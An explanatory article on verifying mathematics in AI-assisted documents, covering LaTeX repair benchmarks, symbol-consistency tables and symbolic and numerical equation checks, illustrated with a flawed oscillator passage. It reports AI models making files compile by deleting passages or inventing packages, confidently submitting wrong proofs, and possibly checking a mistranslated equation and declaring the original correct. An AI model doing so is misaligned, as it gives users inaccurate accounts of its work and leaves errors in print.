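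| Tasks | Number | Average LaTeX commands | Average extra packages | GPT-4o success | Chance per command if length were the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 250 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 78.8% | 97.8% |
| Average | 150 | 51.2 | 3.6 | 58.7% | 99.0% |
| Hard | 40 | 85.9 | 6.6 | 15% | 97.8% |

The last column treats each command as a step and gives the per-command rate implied by the overall success rate. If the number of commands fully explained the failures, the three figures would be about the same. At the rate implied by the average tasks, GPT-4o would have succeeded on 41% of the hard ones instead of 15%. The 15% represents only six successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, but 41% is still outside that range. Something besides the number of commands made the hard tasks harder. TeXpert's results can't identify it, because the benchmark increases commands,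 packages and document components together.

The TeXpert scores also measure how well a model builds a document, and are weak evidence of whether the mathematics is true. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes (59%) were what Kale and Nadadur call logical errors, but these were mainly missed instructions and misplaced material. Another 24% were formatting errors, and 15% involved LaTeX packages. A model asked to typeset the false formula ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ² could do so perfectly and pass. The judges were also models. DeepSeek V3 judged GPT-4o's work, and GPT-4o judged most of the others.

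All the models in that test are now far out of date. By June 2026, First Proof required each entrant to submit its proofs as complete LaTeX documents of up to 12 pages that compiled cleanly, although the organizers tried to repair minor compilation errors. This requirement suggests that typesetting had become a much smaller obstacle than the mathematics, though it isn't a new TeXpert score.

First Proof also separates length from difficulty more clearly. All ten June problems had human proofs of at most eight pages. Three of the four systems solved a geometry problem about a variant of the paper Möbius band, because they could adapt a published proof of a similar result. None made substantial progress on another geometry problem, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Both problems had the same page limit, so the large difference in results probably depended more on how closely each problem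 resembled known work than on length.

Scores can rise as proofs get longer if the models improve in the meantime. The limit on the human proofs rose from five pages in February to eight in June and twelve in October, while the best score rose from six or seven to nine between the last two rounds. The problems and the scoring both changed, so the results don't cleanly measure progress, but they do show that page count alone poorly predicts whether a current model will fail.

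### From contest problems to research

The same system can do much better on contest problems than on research problems. Aletheia earned 95.1% on contest-style proofs, but in the February round of First Proof a majority of assessors accepted its solutions to only six of the ten problems. Liu argues that research is harder because contests have a fixed syllabus and every problem has a solution, whereas a research problem may need a new idea and its proof may run to hundreds of pages. A wrong lemma early on wastes all the work that follows. Research problems therefore differ from contest problems in difficulty and in how much later steps depend on earlier ones, as well as in length.

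| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 contest-style problems (Feng and colleagues) | Aletheia | 95.1% of the marks |
| First Proof, February 2026 (Liu) | Aletheia | 6 of 10 |
| First Proof, June 2026 (Howlett) | ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| First Proof, October 2026 (First Proof) | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 |
| OpenAI's open problems, October 2026 (Liu) | Internal model | Progress on 372 of about 4,000 |

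The low scores at the bottom are for problems that nobody had solved, so they don't show that models got worse after the contest tests. OpenAI reported progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those its model attempted. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Complete solutions therefore make up about 6% of attempts. OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate, but the two figures are hard to compare without knowing how difficult each set of problems was.

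For anyone checking AI-written mathematics, confident wrong proofs matter more than problems a model leaves unsolved. When GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 Erdős conjectures, it ran out of money without a verified proof, so nobody received a false theorem. In First Proof's October round, by contrast, the open-weight system Humanize submitted answers with major errors to all ten problems. Before the February round, according to sociable.co, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and only two held up under expert review.

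## Checking the typeset source and the consistency of symbols

A program can find a missing brace, a misspelled command or a reference to an equation that doesn't exist without interpreting the mathematics. Checking whether γ means the same thing on page 3 and page 30 requires somebody to list the symbols with their definitions and compare the entries, which takes careful reading but little mathematics. Both checks take much less effort than working through the equations, so it makes sense to do them first.

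### What a program can find

A missing brace or an undefined command, such as `\omgea` typed for `\omega`, usually stops the compiler. Some editors continue past the error and produce a PDF with the ω missing from the formula, so the compiler's log is more reliable than the PDF for finding these errors.

Unmatched round brackets don't cause an error, because LaTeX treats them as ordinary characters. A short script can count them, but it will wrongly flag half-open intervals, which pair a square bracket with a round one.

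Errors in cross-references are easier to miss. An author attaches a label to an equation and refers to it by that label, and LaTeX fills in the number. If the label doesn't exist, LaTeX prints two question marks instead and issues only a warning. If the label exists but belongs to the wrong equation, LaTeX gives no warning, so a sentence about differentiating the amplitude formula could point to the resonance formula. A script can speed up the search for such mistakes by printing each sentence beside the equation it refers to. It can also find equation numbers that the author typed by hand, which LaTeX doesn't update when someone inserts a new equation.

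Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, describes a program that scans manuscripts for likely mistakes, much as programmers use a "linter" to scan code. Of its 23 checks, only three need nothing but the manuscript itself:

| What the check needs | Number of checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The manuscript only | 3 | A citation with no bibliography entry, a cross-reference with no label, a figure that the text never mentions |
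| A language model | 10 | Numbers in the text that contradict a table, an abstract that contradicts the body |
| A vision model and a language model | 4 | A caption that doesn't match its figure |
| Databases, a language model or both | 6 | A retracted source, a source that doesn't support the claim |

Samsonau tested two of the first three checks by planting 38 fake citations and 30 broken cross-references in real papers. The program found all but one of the broken cross-references and raised no false alarms. The full set of checks did much worse. Claude Sonnet judged 379 of the program's reports and considered 14% real, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searching databases for a reference by its title, a method Samsonau has since replaced. That search didn't use a language model either, so deterministic checks can also be wrong.

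None of the 23 checks covers symbol definitions or whether equations are correct. They would also miss a reference to the wrong equation. The deterministic check tests only whether the label exists, and the program replaces every cross-reference with a placeholder before the language model processes the text, so the model can't identify which equation the author meant.

### Repairs that compile

An author whose document won't compile can paste it into a chat and ask a model to fix it. TeXpert had models write new LaTeX, whereas *TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) had them repair broken files. The study began with 168 real LaTeX crashes, mostly from the help site TeX Stack Exchange. Undefined commands caused 18.5% of them. Faulty braces and faults in the markers that separate formulas from text each caused 8.9%.

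Venkateshmurthy then broke working documents on purpose in two ways and compared the results with real crashes. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted all three sets:

| Fault | Documents | Repaired file compiles | Repaired file matches the original exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as deleting a brace or misspelling a command | 391 | 90.5% | 48.1% |
| Faults modeled on the real crashes | 391 | 81.3% | 33.5% |
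| Real crashes | 88 | 67.0% | Not reported |

The last rate represents 59 successes, so the true figure could be from about 57% to 76%. Even the top of that range is below the rates for artificial faults. A repair tool tested only on deleted braces will therefore look better than it is.

Among the real crashes, the model repaired all 14 faults in braces and formula markers but only 4 of the 10 undefined commands. The formula often shows where a missing brace belongs. An undefined command, however, may be the author's own shorthand, and without its definition any repair is a guess. For example, an undefined `\damp` in an equation could stand for γ, c/m or c/(2m), and all three would compile.

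These rates probably understate what a current assistant can do, because the models received the broken file without the compiler's error message and Venkateshmurthy tested few of the strongest closed models. But an error message only identifies the undefined command, so a model would still have to infer what the author meant by it.

A model can also get a document to compile without restoring the original text. In one group of documents, Venkateshmurthy deleted the line that loads a package, an add-on that supplies extra commands. The model got 77.8% of these documents to compile but restored the original text in only 5.6%. (Both percentages are consistent with as few as 18 documents, so the group may have been small.) The model often invented a substitute package instead, or deleted the passages that needed the missing one.

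Some of the inexact repairs were probably harmless, because an exact match requires the same characters throughout, and two packages can supply the same command. Others can change the mathematics. Suppose a document uses the `bm` package to print vectors in bold, so that a bold **x** is a vector and a plain x is its length. If the package is missing, a model can make the file compile by removing every bold command, but then the vector and its length look identical.

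A single missing brace can do similar damage. Take the correct amplitude formula, with its final brace left out:

`\frac{F_0}{\sqrt{(k - m\omega^2)^2 + (c\omega)^2}`

Adding a closing brace at the end correctly puts the whole sum under the root, while adding it after `(k - m\omega^2)^2` puts only the first term there. Both versions compile, but for a force of 1 N at resonance the first gives an amplitude of 0.10 m and the second gives 0.011 m.

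To measure this kind of damage, Venkateshmurthy extracted the text from 28,129 repaired documents and compared it with the originals. The typical repair was faithful, with a median similarity of 1.0 for all seven models. But 13.6% to 18.5% of repairs, depending on the model, scored below 0.95, meaning they had lost or altered a noticeable part of the text.

Those figures are little help in checking equations. In a document of 1,000 words and symbols, one changed sign leaves the similarity at 0.999. Text extraction usually ignores bold type and can drop square roots and bars, as it did in the false alarms described earlier, so a repair could lose these and still get a perfect score. Comparing the source line by line before and after the repair is more useful. If the model edited forty lines to fix one missing line, somebody should read all forty.

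### Building a symbol table

Once the source compiles and its references resolve, the symbols are next. The check works like this:

1. List every symbol with its subscripts, accents and typeface.
2. Beside each one, copy the phrase or equation that defines it and note the location.
3. Record what type of object it is, its units, and its scope (the part of the document where the definition applies).
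4. Sort the list by symbol to find letters with no definition or with more than one.
5. Sort it again by definition to find quantities with more than one symbol.
6. Compare each later formula with the definitions it relies on, in case the convention has changed without notice.

The details in the first step prevent many false alarms. The oscillator passage uses ω for the driving frequency, ω₀ for the natural frequency and ωᵣ for the resonance frequency, so a script that dropped the subscripts would report one symbol with three meanings. Typeface can matter just as much, because a typeset version would have the mass m in italics and the m in N/m, for meters, upright.

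Recording the type helps when the same notation has several meanings, as |x| does for numbers and sets. The system in *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* collects information about x from the surrounding proof and replaces |x| with a specific meaning only when a single reading remains. Someone filling in a table by hand can likewise flag a symbol that still has two possible readings instead of choosing the likelier one.

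Here is the table for the oscillator passage:

| Symbol | Definition in the passage | Type | Units | Scope | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | "stiffness k" | Constant | N/m | Whole passage | |
| m | "a mass m" | Constant | kg | Whole passage | |
| c | Drag force is −cẋ | Constant | kg/s | Whole passage | |
| x | None | Function of time | m | Whole passage | Undefined |
| t | None | Variable | s | Whole passage | Undefined |
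| F₀ | Driving force is F₀ cos ωt | Constant | N | Whole passage | |
| ω | Driving force is F₀ cos ωt | Variable | rad/s | Whole passage | |
| ω₀ | Natural frequency, ω₀² = k/m | Constant | rad/s | Whole passage | |
| A | Amplitude, with a formula | Function of ω | m | Whole passage | |
| γ | Damping rate, γ = c/(2m) | Constant | s⁻¹ | General formulas | **Two definitions** |
| γ | Damping rate, γ = c/m | Constant | s⁻¹ | Worked example | **Two definitions** |
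| ωᵣ | Resonance frequency, ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ² | Constant | rad/s | General formulas | **Two formulas** |
| ωᵣ | Resonance frequency, ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ² | Constant | rad/s | Worked example | **Two formulas** |

The two rows for γ have the same name, type and units but different defining equations. If the table recorded only "damping rate", it would have a single row for γ and the clash would not be flagged.

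The table also shows that the two formulas for ωᵣ conflict, but not which is right. The flags on x and t are less serious. Most physicists will assume that x is position and t is time, but the author could define them in a few words. The table doesn't flag the missing square in the amplitude formula, although the units column has the information needed to find it.

The fifth step would matter if the passage were part of a longer document that also drew on the University of Virginia notes, which write λ for c/(2m). Sorting the symbols by definition would put γ and λ side by side. Neither symbol is wrong, but a reader who saw both could think the oscillator had two kinds of damping.

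An unstated change of convention is harder to find because the author may never write a second definition. Suppose a document defines γ as c/(2m) and later copies the amplitude formula from The Feynman Lectures on Physics without its definition, γ = c/m. The table then has only one row for γ, so it doesn't show the conflict. The reader has to substitute c/(2m) into the copied formula, which makes the damping term γ²ω² equal to c²ω²/(4m²), a quarter of what it should be.

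The table also needs rows for conventions that don't belong to any letter, such as which direction counts as positive, whether a sequence starts at 0 or 1, and whether "log" means base 2, base 10 or base e. A list of letters alone would have had no row for the sign convention behind OpenAI's three withdrawals.

### When a letter may change its meaning

Mathematicians reuse letters on purpose. One proof may let K be a compact set and the next may let K be a field, and readers aren't confused because each definition applies only within its proof. A checker that ignores this will report an error each time a letter is redefined. In a chapter with 20 proofs that each introduce their own constant C, it will raise 19 false alarms. Some authors also state that C is a constant whose value may change from line to line.

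Recording the scope removes most of these alarms. LaTeX source often marks where a proof begins and ends, so a program can discard the proof's definitions at its end. AnnoMathTeX, the annotation tool described in *Fast Linking of Mathematical Wikidata Entities in Wikipedia Articles Using Annotation Recommendation*, ignores scope by default. When a user labels one E as energy, it gives every other E in the document the same label unless the user switches to local annotation. This saves a lot of clicking in a short article. In the oscillator passage, it would give both uses of γ the same label and hide the clash.

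Scope can also hide a real error. If the numerical part of the passage were set off as a separate example, a program might treat γ = c/m as a local definition and not flag the conflict. But the example would still use a resonance formula that assumes the other definition. Reusing a letter is safe only if no formula containing it is carried from one scope into another, so a checker should look closely at any formula in a proof or example that comes from elsewhere.

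Documents that combine several fields need more care because each field has its own notation. *Automated Extraction of Mechanical Constitutive Models from Scientific Literature* (2026) gives the example of φ, which could mean porosity in a study of rock properties and the angle of internal friction in soil mechanics. A report on a dam's foundations might well need both quantities.

That work treats the task as finding a one-to-one match between the symbols in an equation and their physical meanings. This is reasonable for a single equation but would fail for a whole document. A one-to-one match can't represent a symbol with two meanings or a quantity with two symbols, which are the faults a symbol check should find.

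### How well software fills in the table

Researchers have been trying to automate this work for more than a decade. The *Mathematical Language Processing Project* (2014) was one early attempt. For *Symlink*, Lai, Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues (2022) assembled papers from computer science, biology, physics, mathematics and economics in which annotators had linked symbols to descriptions. They still considered the field far from practical use.

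*SemEval 2022 Task 12* (2022), a competition based on this dataset, gives an example in which a paper mentions "a covariance matrix of I" and the annotators linked I to the words "covariance matrix". I is presumably the identity matrix, so the phrase gives its role in the sentence rather than its definition. The rules also required each annotated symbol to have at least one description, so a model trained only on this data would have no examples of an undefined symbol.

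Large language models can read the surrounding text much better than those earlier systems if they receive it. In *RealMath* (2025), a test based on research papers, models failed some questions because only the original paper explained the notation. They sometimes guessed what a symbol meant and sometimes replied that they didn't know. Anyone who asks a model to check a single equation should therefore also paste in the relevant rows of the symbol table.

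Sibuet, Saggion and Rossi (2026), in *MioFFAn*, split the job into stages and measured each one separately. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on six excerpts from engineering papers:

| Stage | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the symbols in a formula | 57.7% | Share of the letters in the experts' symbols that the model also included |
| Grouping symbols by meaning | 96.9% | Agreement with the experts' groups |
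| Finding the passage that defines each symbol | 14.9% | Overlap with the passages the experts marked |

The 96.9% leaves out the model's own mistakes in finding symbols, because the model received the experts' list of symbols for that stage and for the next one. It also measures only whether the model grouped the right symbols together, not how it worded the definitions. A program that grouped identical letters might do well too, because a symbol rarely changes meaning within one formula. The oscillator passage would be a harder test.

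The 14.9% is less bad than it looks, because a model that marks twelve passages, including the only correct one, scores about 15% on this measure. Sibuet and colleagues found that the model often identified the right context but highlighted a whole paragraph instead of a short sentence. These figures come from a small model and only six excerpts, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. They suggest, though, that finding the exact definition is a separate skill from knowing roughly what a symbol means.

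Asking for more candidate definitions can improve coverage but also create more checking. In *SciDef*, Kučera, Mandl and Echizen (2026) tested models on 268 definitions of scientific terms from 75 papers. The setting with the best coverage found a match for 86.4% of the definitions but also produced many surplus ones. In a symbol table, each surplus definition could look like a second meaning that somebody would have to rule out.

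*SciDocBench*, a broader test by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes a task very close to the procedure above. It asks a model to build an index of a paper's notation, with each symbol's type, definition, context and first appearance. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 57.1 out of 100, on the group of tasks containing this task. That group also covers extracting experimental methods and mapping how equations depend on each other, so the score for notation alone could be higher or lower. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary papers, because Wu and colleagues removed any question that four strong models all answered perfectly.

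One failure they describe is a mistake about scope. When asked for the metrics in one section of a paper, Claude Opus 5 listed all four but added two that didn't belong there. A model that made the same mistake in a symbol table would list a definition under a section where it doesn't apply.

Some AI reviewers already include a notation check. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rederives a paper's arguments step by step and looks for notation that changes between derivations. The system produced 1,299 reports on 30 draft papers, and the papers' authors accepted 70.6% of them as real problems. That figure covers everything from typos to experiment design, so it isn't the precision of the notation check, and it doesn't measure how many problems the system missed.

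Each of the system's reports cites a specific place in the paper, which is a good rule for symbol tables too. If a model has to quote every definition word for word, a simple search can confirm that the quotation exists. Sibuet and colleagues similarly discard any proposed symbol that has no exact match in the source. A person can then concentrate on the symbols with no definition or more than one, and on the formulas that use them.

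Reading formulas aloud is a related task, because a useful reading must include what the letters stand for. In *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?* (2026), Volbach and Schlippe asked five models to put 120 formulas from six fields into words. The average score for plain readings without surrounding text was 69.3%. Scores were lower for formulas containing variable names such as GDP (65.2%), capital letters (65.8%) and Greek letters (68.1%), and higher for those with sums (78.2%), though only seven formulas had sums.

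Volbach and Schlippe single out names, capitals and Greek letters as difficult, but the gaps are small, and formulas with subscripts scored only 66.0%. The scores measure how closely the wording matches reference readings, so a correct reading in unusual words scores lower. The evidence that context helps is stronger. When the models also had to explain the symbols, giving them the surrounding article raised the score for formulas with Greek letters from 27.6% to 39.1%, the largest relative gain for any feature.

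Brackets accounted for the largest share of the differences in wording, between 24% and 38%. Many were harmless, such as "the quantity" in place of "open parenthesis". Others could make a formula impossible to reconstruct. For example, someone who hears (k − mω²)² as "k minus m omega squared, squared" could easily write k − (mω²)². A symbol table should therefore quote each defining equation exactly, even when it also explains the equation in words.

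## Checking equations by calculation

Software can test an equation in a fraction of a second, but a person or a program first has to translate the LaTeX into a formula the software can evaluate. This translation is often the weakest part of the check. If it is wrong, the software tests a different equation from the one on the page, and the result doesn't show the error.

### From LaTeX to a formula

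The first step is to parse the LaTeX into an expression tree, which shows what each operation applies to. For ω₀² − 2γ², subtraction is at the top, with the square of ω₀ on one branch and twice the square of γ on the other. A computer algebra system can simplify this tree, differentiate it, or replace its letters with numbers.

The LaTeX alone may not determine the right tree. *Neural Machine Translation for Mathematical Formulae* (Petersen, Schubotz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of (x)ₙ, which has three meanings in different branches of mathematics. With x = 5 and n = 2, it could be 5 × 6 = 30, 5 × 4 = 20, or the binomial coefficient 10.

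Whoever translates the formula also has to supply facts that the text leaves implicit, such as which letters are functions and which values each letter can take. In the oscillator passage, x is a function of time. If a program treats it as an ordinary variable, its derivatives are zero, and mẍ + cẋ + kx reduces to kx. SymPy treats each letter as a complex number by default, so it won't simplify √(m²) to m until the user declares that m is positive. A good symbol table already contains most of this information, including the definitions that later equations depend on.

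### Testing the oscillator passage

The easiest test is unit analysis, which replaces each letter with its units. It finds the missing square in the amplitude formula but not the incorrect plus sign in ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ². Numerical factors have no units, so it also misses the factor of two between the definitions of γ. It is little use in pure mathematics, where most quantities have no units. Software can check units automatically. The AI reviewer Skepthical, built by Zubeldia and colleagues, uses one program for units and another for symbolic equality.

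A second test is to look at limiting cases, where the answer is known or easy to work out. Here the choice of case matters a good deal:

| Case | Correct amplitude | Amplitude in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow pushes (ω near 0) | F₀/k | F₀/k |
| Very fast pushes | F₀/(mω²) | F₀/(mω²) |
| No damping (c = 0) | F₀/\|k − mω²\| | F₀/\|k − mω²\| |
| Pushes at the natural frequency | F₀/(cω₀) | F₀/√(cω₀) |

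The faulty formula passes the three most obvious cases and fails only the last. At the natural frequency, the spring force cancels the mass's inertia, so the push has to balance only the drag. The maximum drag is cω₀A, so A = F₀/(cω₀).

The incorrect plus sign also passes the obvious test of setting the damping to zero, because both versions of the resonance formula then give ωᵣ = ω₀. Increasing the damping reveals the error, because the resonance frequency should fall but the faulty formula makes it rise. Neither test detects the mix-up over γ.

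Recomputing a step of the derivation is more work but finds more. Suppose the motion settles into x = A cos(ωt − φ), where φ is the angle by which the mass lags behind the pushes. Putting this into the equation of motion and matching the cosine and sine parts gives

(k − mω²)A = F₀ cos φ and cωA = F₀ sin φ.

Squaring both equations and adding them gives A²[(k − mω²)² + c²ω²] = F₀², so the second term under the root must be (cω)². Differentiating this amplitude gives ωᵣ² = k/m − c²/(2m²), as before.

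That result allows a fourth test, which is to subtract one side of an equation from the other and simplify the difference with the software. If the difference is zero, the equation is true under the assumptions supplied. With γ = c/(2m), the passage's first resonance formula becomes k/m + c²/(2m²). Subtracting this from the recomputed value leaves −c²/m², which is zero only if there is no damping, so the plus sign is wrong.

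It helps to fix the amplitude formula before differentiating it, because a checker who trusted the faulty version could change the wrong equation. The faulty version peaks at about 4.99 rad/s, which differs from both of the passage's resonance formulas and from the correct answer of 4.80 rad/s.

None of these tests finds the conflicting definitions of γ when applied to one equation at a time, because each equation is acceptable on its own. The checker can find the error by substituting the nearest definition, γ = c/m, into ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ², which gives k/m − 2c²/m². This differs from the recomputed value by 3c²/(2m²), or 6 with the numbers in the passage, which is the gap between 23 and 17. The checker can also list both definitions and notice that they require c/m to equal c/(2m).

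A recent automatic checker has this blind spot. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that extracts equations from a model's reasoning as the model writes it and uses SymPy to compare the two sides at sampled values. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. The program ignores the surrounding text and skips both definitions and equations whose two sides contain different letters. In the oscillator passage, it could therefore test only 25 − 8 = 17.

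On 2,700 mathematics problems, the program flagged an equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. For Qwen3-30B, the published rates imply that about half of the flagged answers reached the right final result. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, and in other cases the model may have made a mistake and then recovered. Even so, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% when the program pointed out each failure and let the model continue from there.

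### Substituting random numbers

Software can't always simplify the difference between the two sides of a true equation to zero. It may lack the right rule, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide whether the two sides are equal for every formula built from functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. *HARDMath2* (2025), which presents a set of applied mathematics problems written by students, reports that SymPy's built-in equality check wasn't enough, so the grading program gave every letter a random value between one and two and compared the results.

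For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that a false equation passes such a test. Move everything to one side, so that the claim becomes P = 0, and let d be the degree of P, meaning the largest sum of exponents in any one term. Then choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a finite set S. If P isn't identically zero,

Pr(P = 0 at the chosen values) ≤ d/|S|,

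where |S| is the number of values in the set.

For example, expanding the expression under the root in the correct amplitude formula gives

(k − mω²)² + c²ω² = k² − 2kmω² + m²ω⁴ + c²ω².

The term m²ω⁴ has the highest degree, 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose a document contains a false version of this expansion, also with no term above degree 6. In each round, a program picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 for each of the four letters. The false version passes one round with probability at most 6/1,000, or 0.6%. It passes three independent rounds with probability at most 0.006³, about one in 4.6 million. The program must use exact whole numbers, because m²ω⁴ can reach 10¹⁸ and ordinary decimal arithmetic would round values that large.

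The bound also works for fractions of polynomials once somebody multiplies out the denominators, provided none of them is zero at the chosen values. It doesn't extend to functions in general, because it depends on a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable having at most d roots, and other functions can have infinitely many. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so the false equation sin(πx) = 0 would pass every round of the test above.

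A false equation can also hold over a whole range of values. The equation √(x²) = x fails only when x is negative, so testing random values between one and two would never expose the error. Test values should include negative numbers, fractions, and very large and small numbers, unless the document rules them out.

### What happens with correct formulas

The fullest test of this process is from before the current generation of language models. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, checked an online reference work published by NIST, the US standards agency. Its editors had proofread it for years, so nearly every formula should have passed. Its LaTeX also identifies many functions explicitly, which makes it much easier to translate than an ordinary paper. The results in Mathematica were:

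| Stage | Equations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for testing | 6,623 | |
| Translated | 4,713 | 71% of those suitable |
| Difference simplified to zero | 1,235 | 26% of those translated |
| Passed at every test value | 784 | 23% of the 3,474 tested numerically |
| Failed at one or more test values | 1,784 | 51% of the 3,474 tested numerically |

Altogether, the software verified about 30% of the suitable equations. Most of the other numerical tests ran out of time. The 1,784 failures were mainly false alarms. *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023) gives three possible explanations for a failed test: the original equation is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the software has a bug. In this study, the main causes of failure were missing conditions and branch cuts.

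Missing conditions lead to tests at values where an equation isn't meant to hold. The library often states a condition in the surrounding text or a section title, where the translator couldn't use it. To measure how often the numerical test raised false alarms, Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran it on the 1,235 equations that Mathematica had already verified symbolically. Of these, 94 (7.6%) failed, nearly always because the test values were unsuitable.

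Branch cuts cause problems because some functions have several possible values and software has to choose one. The inverse cotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. These answers differ by π, and each is correct under its program's convention. A similar problem affects the oscillator's phase lag, for which the derivation above gives tan φ = cω/(k − mω²). At ω = 6 rad/s the true lag is about 132.5°, but taking the inverse tangent of the right-hand side gives −47.5°.

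Rounding can also make a correct equation fail a numerical check. For very small x, (1 − cos x)/x² is close to 0.5, but at x = 10⁻⁸ ordinary computer arithmetic rounds cos x to exactly 1, so the expression evaluates to zero. Repeating the calculation with more digits usually shows whether rounding caused the failure.

A numerical test has to accept small differences to allow for rounding, so it misses some errors. Greiner-Petter and colleagues accepted any difference below 0.001. If the force on the oscillator were 0.001 N instead of 1 N, the correct amplitude at resonance would be 0.00010 m and the faulty formula would give 0.00027 m. The faulty value is nearly three times the correct one, but the formula would pass because the difference is less than 0.001. Measuring the difference as a percentage would catch this error, although percentages cause other problems with large whole numbers.

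Mathematica also had bugs. For one true equation involving an integral, it calculated a difference of about 0.399 between the two sides at a test value of 1.5. When the researchers entered the same value as 3/2, it returned no definite answer, because part of the formula it had produced became infinity divided by infinity.

The most worrying result was an equation that passed. The library defines the second derivative of f as the derivative of its first derivative:

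d²f/dx² = d/dx (df/dx).

The translator didn't recognize f as a function, so Mathematica treated it as a constant. Both sides became zero, and the software verified that 0 = 0. It would also have verified the equation with a minus sign on the right-hand side.

The effort did find real mistakes. An earlier round of tests with the same translator exposed a wrong sign that had also appeared in the printed handbook, and the editors corrected the online version in 2017. Still, one sign error is a small yield from thousands of checks on a document that experts had already proofread. An unreviewed document written by a model probably contains more errors, but it lacks the library's careful labels.

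### Right answers in the wrong notation

Much of the recent evidence on equivalence checking comes from training language models. A program compares a model's final answer with an answer key and rewards the model if the two match. This is easier than checking a document because someone has already supplied the correct answer, but the program still has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number.

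Rule-based answer checkers often reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them were correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. Two language models judged which answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 that they labeled correct found only one mistake. The most common causes of wrongful rejection were extra words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as writing an interval where the key has an inequality. To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers the rule-based checker rejects.

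Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without needing judges by rewriting known answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the default LaTeX setting of one common checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, and a period at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. Stripping out such characters before comparing formulas automatically is an easy fix.

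One of the four used SymPy when simpler comparisons failed. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, mostly because it couldn't parse them, and accepted the rest. However, it also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a difference of 0.01%. This tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but not for a count.

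*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys research on such errors. In one study it cites, by Huang and colleagues, rule-based checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. AI judges tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. In another study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. False acceptances matter more when checking a document because they can leave errors in print, while a false rejection takes a few minutes to resolve. It is therefore sensible to let the calculation decide when it can and, if an AI judge approves an equation that failed the calculation, to check the notation before accepting the equation.

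### When a model writes the test

Earlier translators often failed on unfamiliar LaTeX. Petersen and colleagues trained a neural network that exactly recovered 95.1% of formulas exported from Mathematica, compared with 2.7% for Mathematica's importer. On 100 formulas from the NIST library, the network got only five right. Most of the others contained symbols that were missing from its training data. In *Do the Math*, Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues used the surrounding text to interpret formulas in Wikipedia, for instance to decide whether π(x + y) is a multiplication or the number of primes up to x + y. Their system translated 27% of the expressions and verified 358 of 1,516 equations.

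Language models have made it much easier to get code that runs. In *From Euler to AI* (2025), GPT-4o converted formulas for mathematical constants into SymPy code, and a run on 847 formulas needed only 16 rounds of correction. But those corrections were for code that failed to run. A formula with the wrong sign still runs, so the figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o translated the formulas correctly.

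A model can therefore mistranslate an equation and then verify its own version. Asked to check ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ², it might type the familiar minus sign into its code without noticing the plus sign on the page. SymPy would correctly confirm the equation in the code, and the model would report that the document's equation was right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, warns that an error shared by the author and the checker can pass undetected. An error can also go undetected when the checker tests a claim with only one set of random numbers.

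Adding a calculator to a model doesn't guarantee better answers. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system in which a model splits a problem into parts and a SymPy program checks them. The checking program passed all 42 of its own tests. But on a set of 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. Most of the variation came from how the model split up the problems. The checker caught some real slips, including a wrong discriminant that the model then corrected. However, it could not have improved on the model's score, because the model could already solve all 20 problems alone.

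Two precautions make a model's test more trustworthy. The first is to have the software convert the formula in the code back into LaTeX. A person can then compare it with the original by eye, without redoing the mathematics, and would see if a plus sign had become a minus. The second is to change a sign in the code on purpose and rerun the test. If the altered equation still passes, as the one about the second derivative would, the test isn't checking the equation.

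## Checking equations against the sources they cite

A document can quote two books exactly and still give a wrong answer if the books define the same symbol differently. The gamma distribution, often used to model waiting times, is a common example.

Suppose calls reach a help line at random, two per hour on average. The wait for the third call follows a gamma distribution with α = 3, the number of calls, and β = 2, their hourly rate. The mean wait is α/β, or 1.5 hours. Some books instead define β as a scale, here the average gap between calls. Under that definition, β = 2 means the calls come two hours apart on average, and the mean wait for the third is αβ, or 6 hours.

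| | β is a rate | β is a scale |
|---|---|---|
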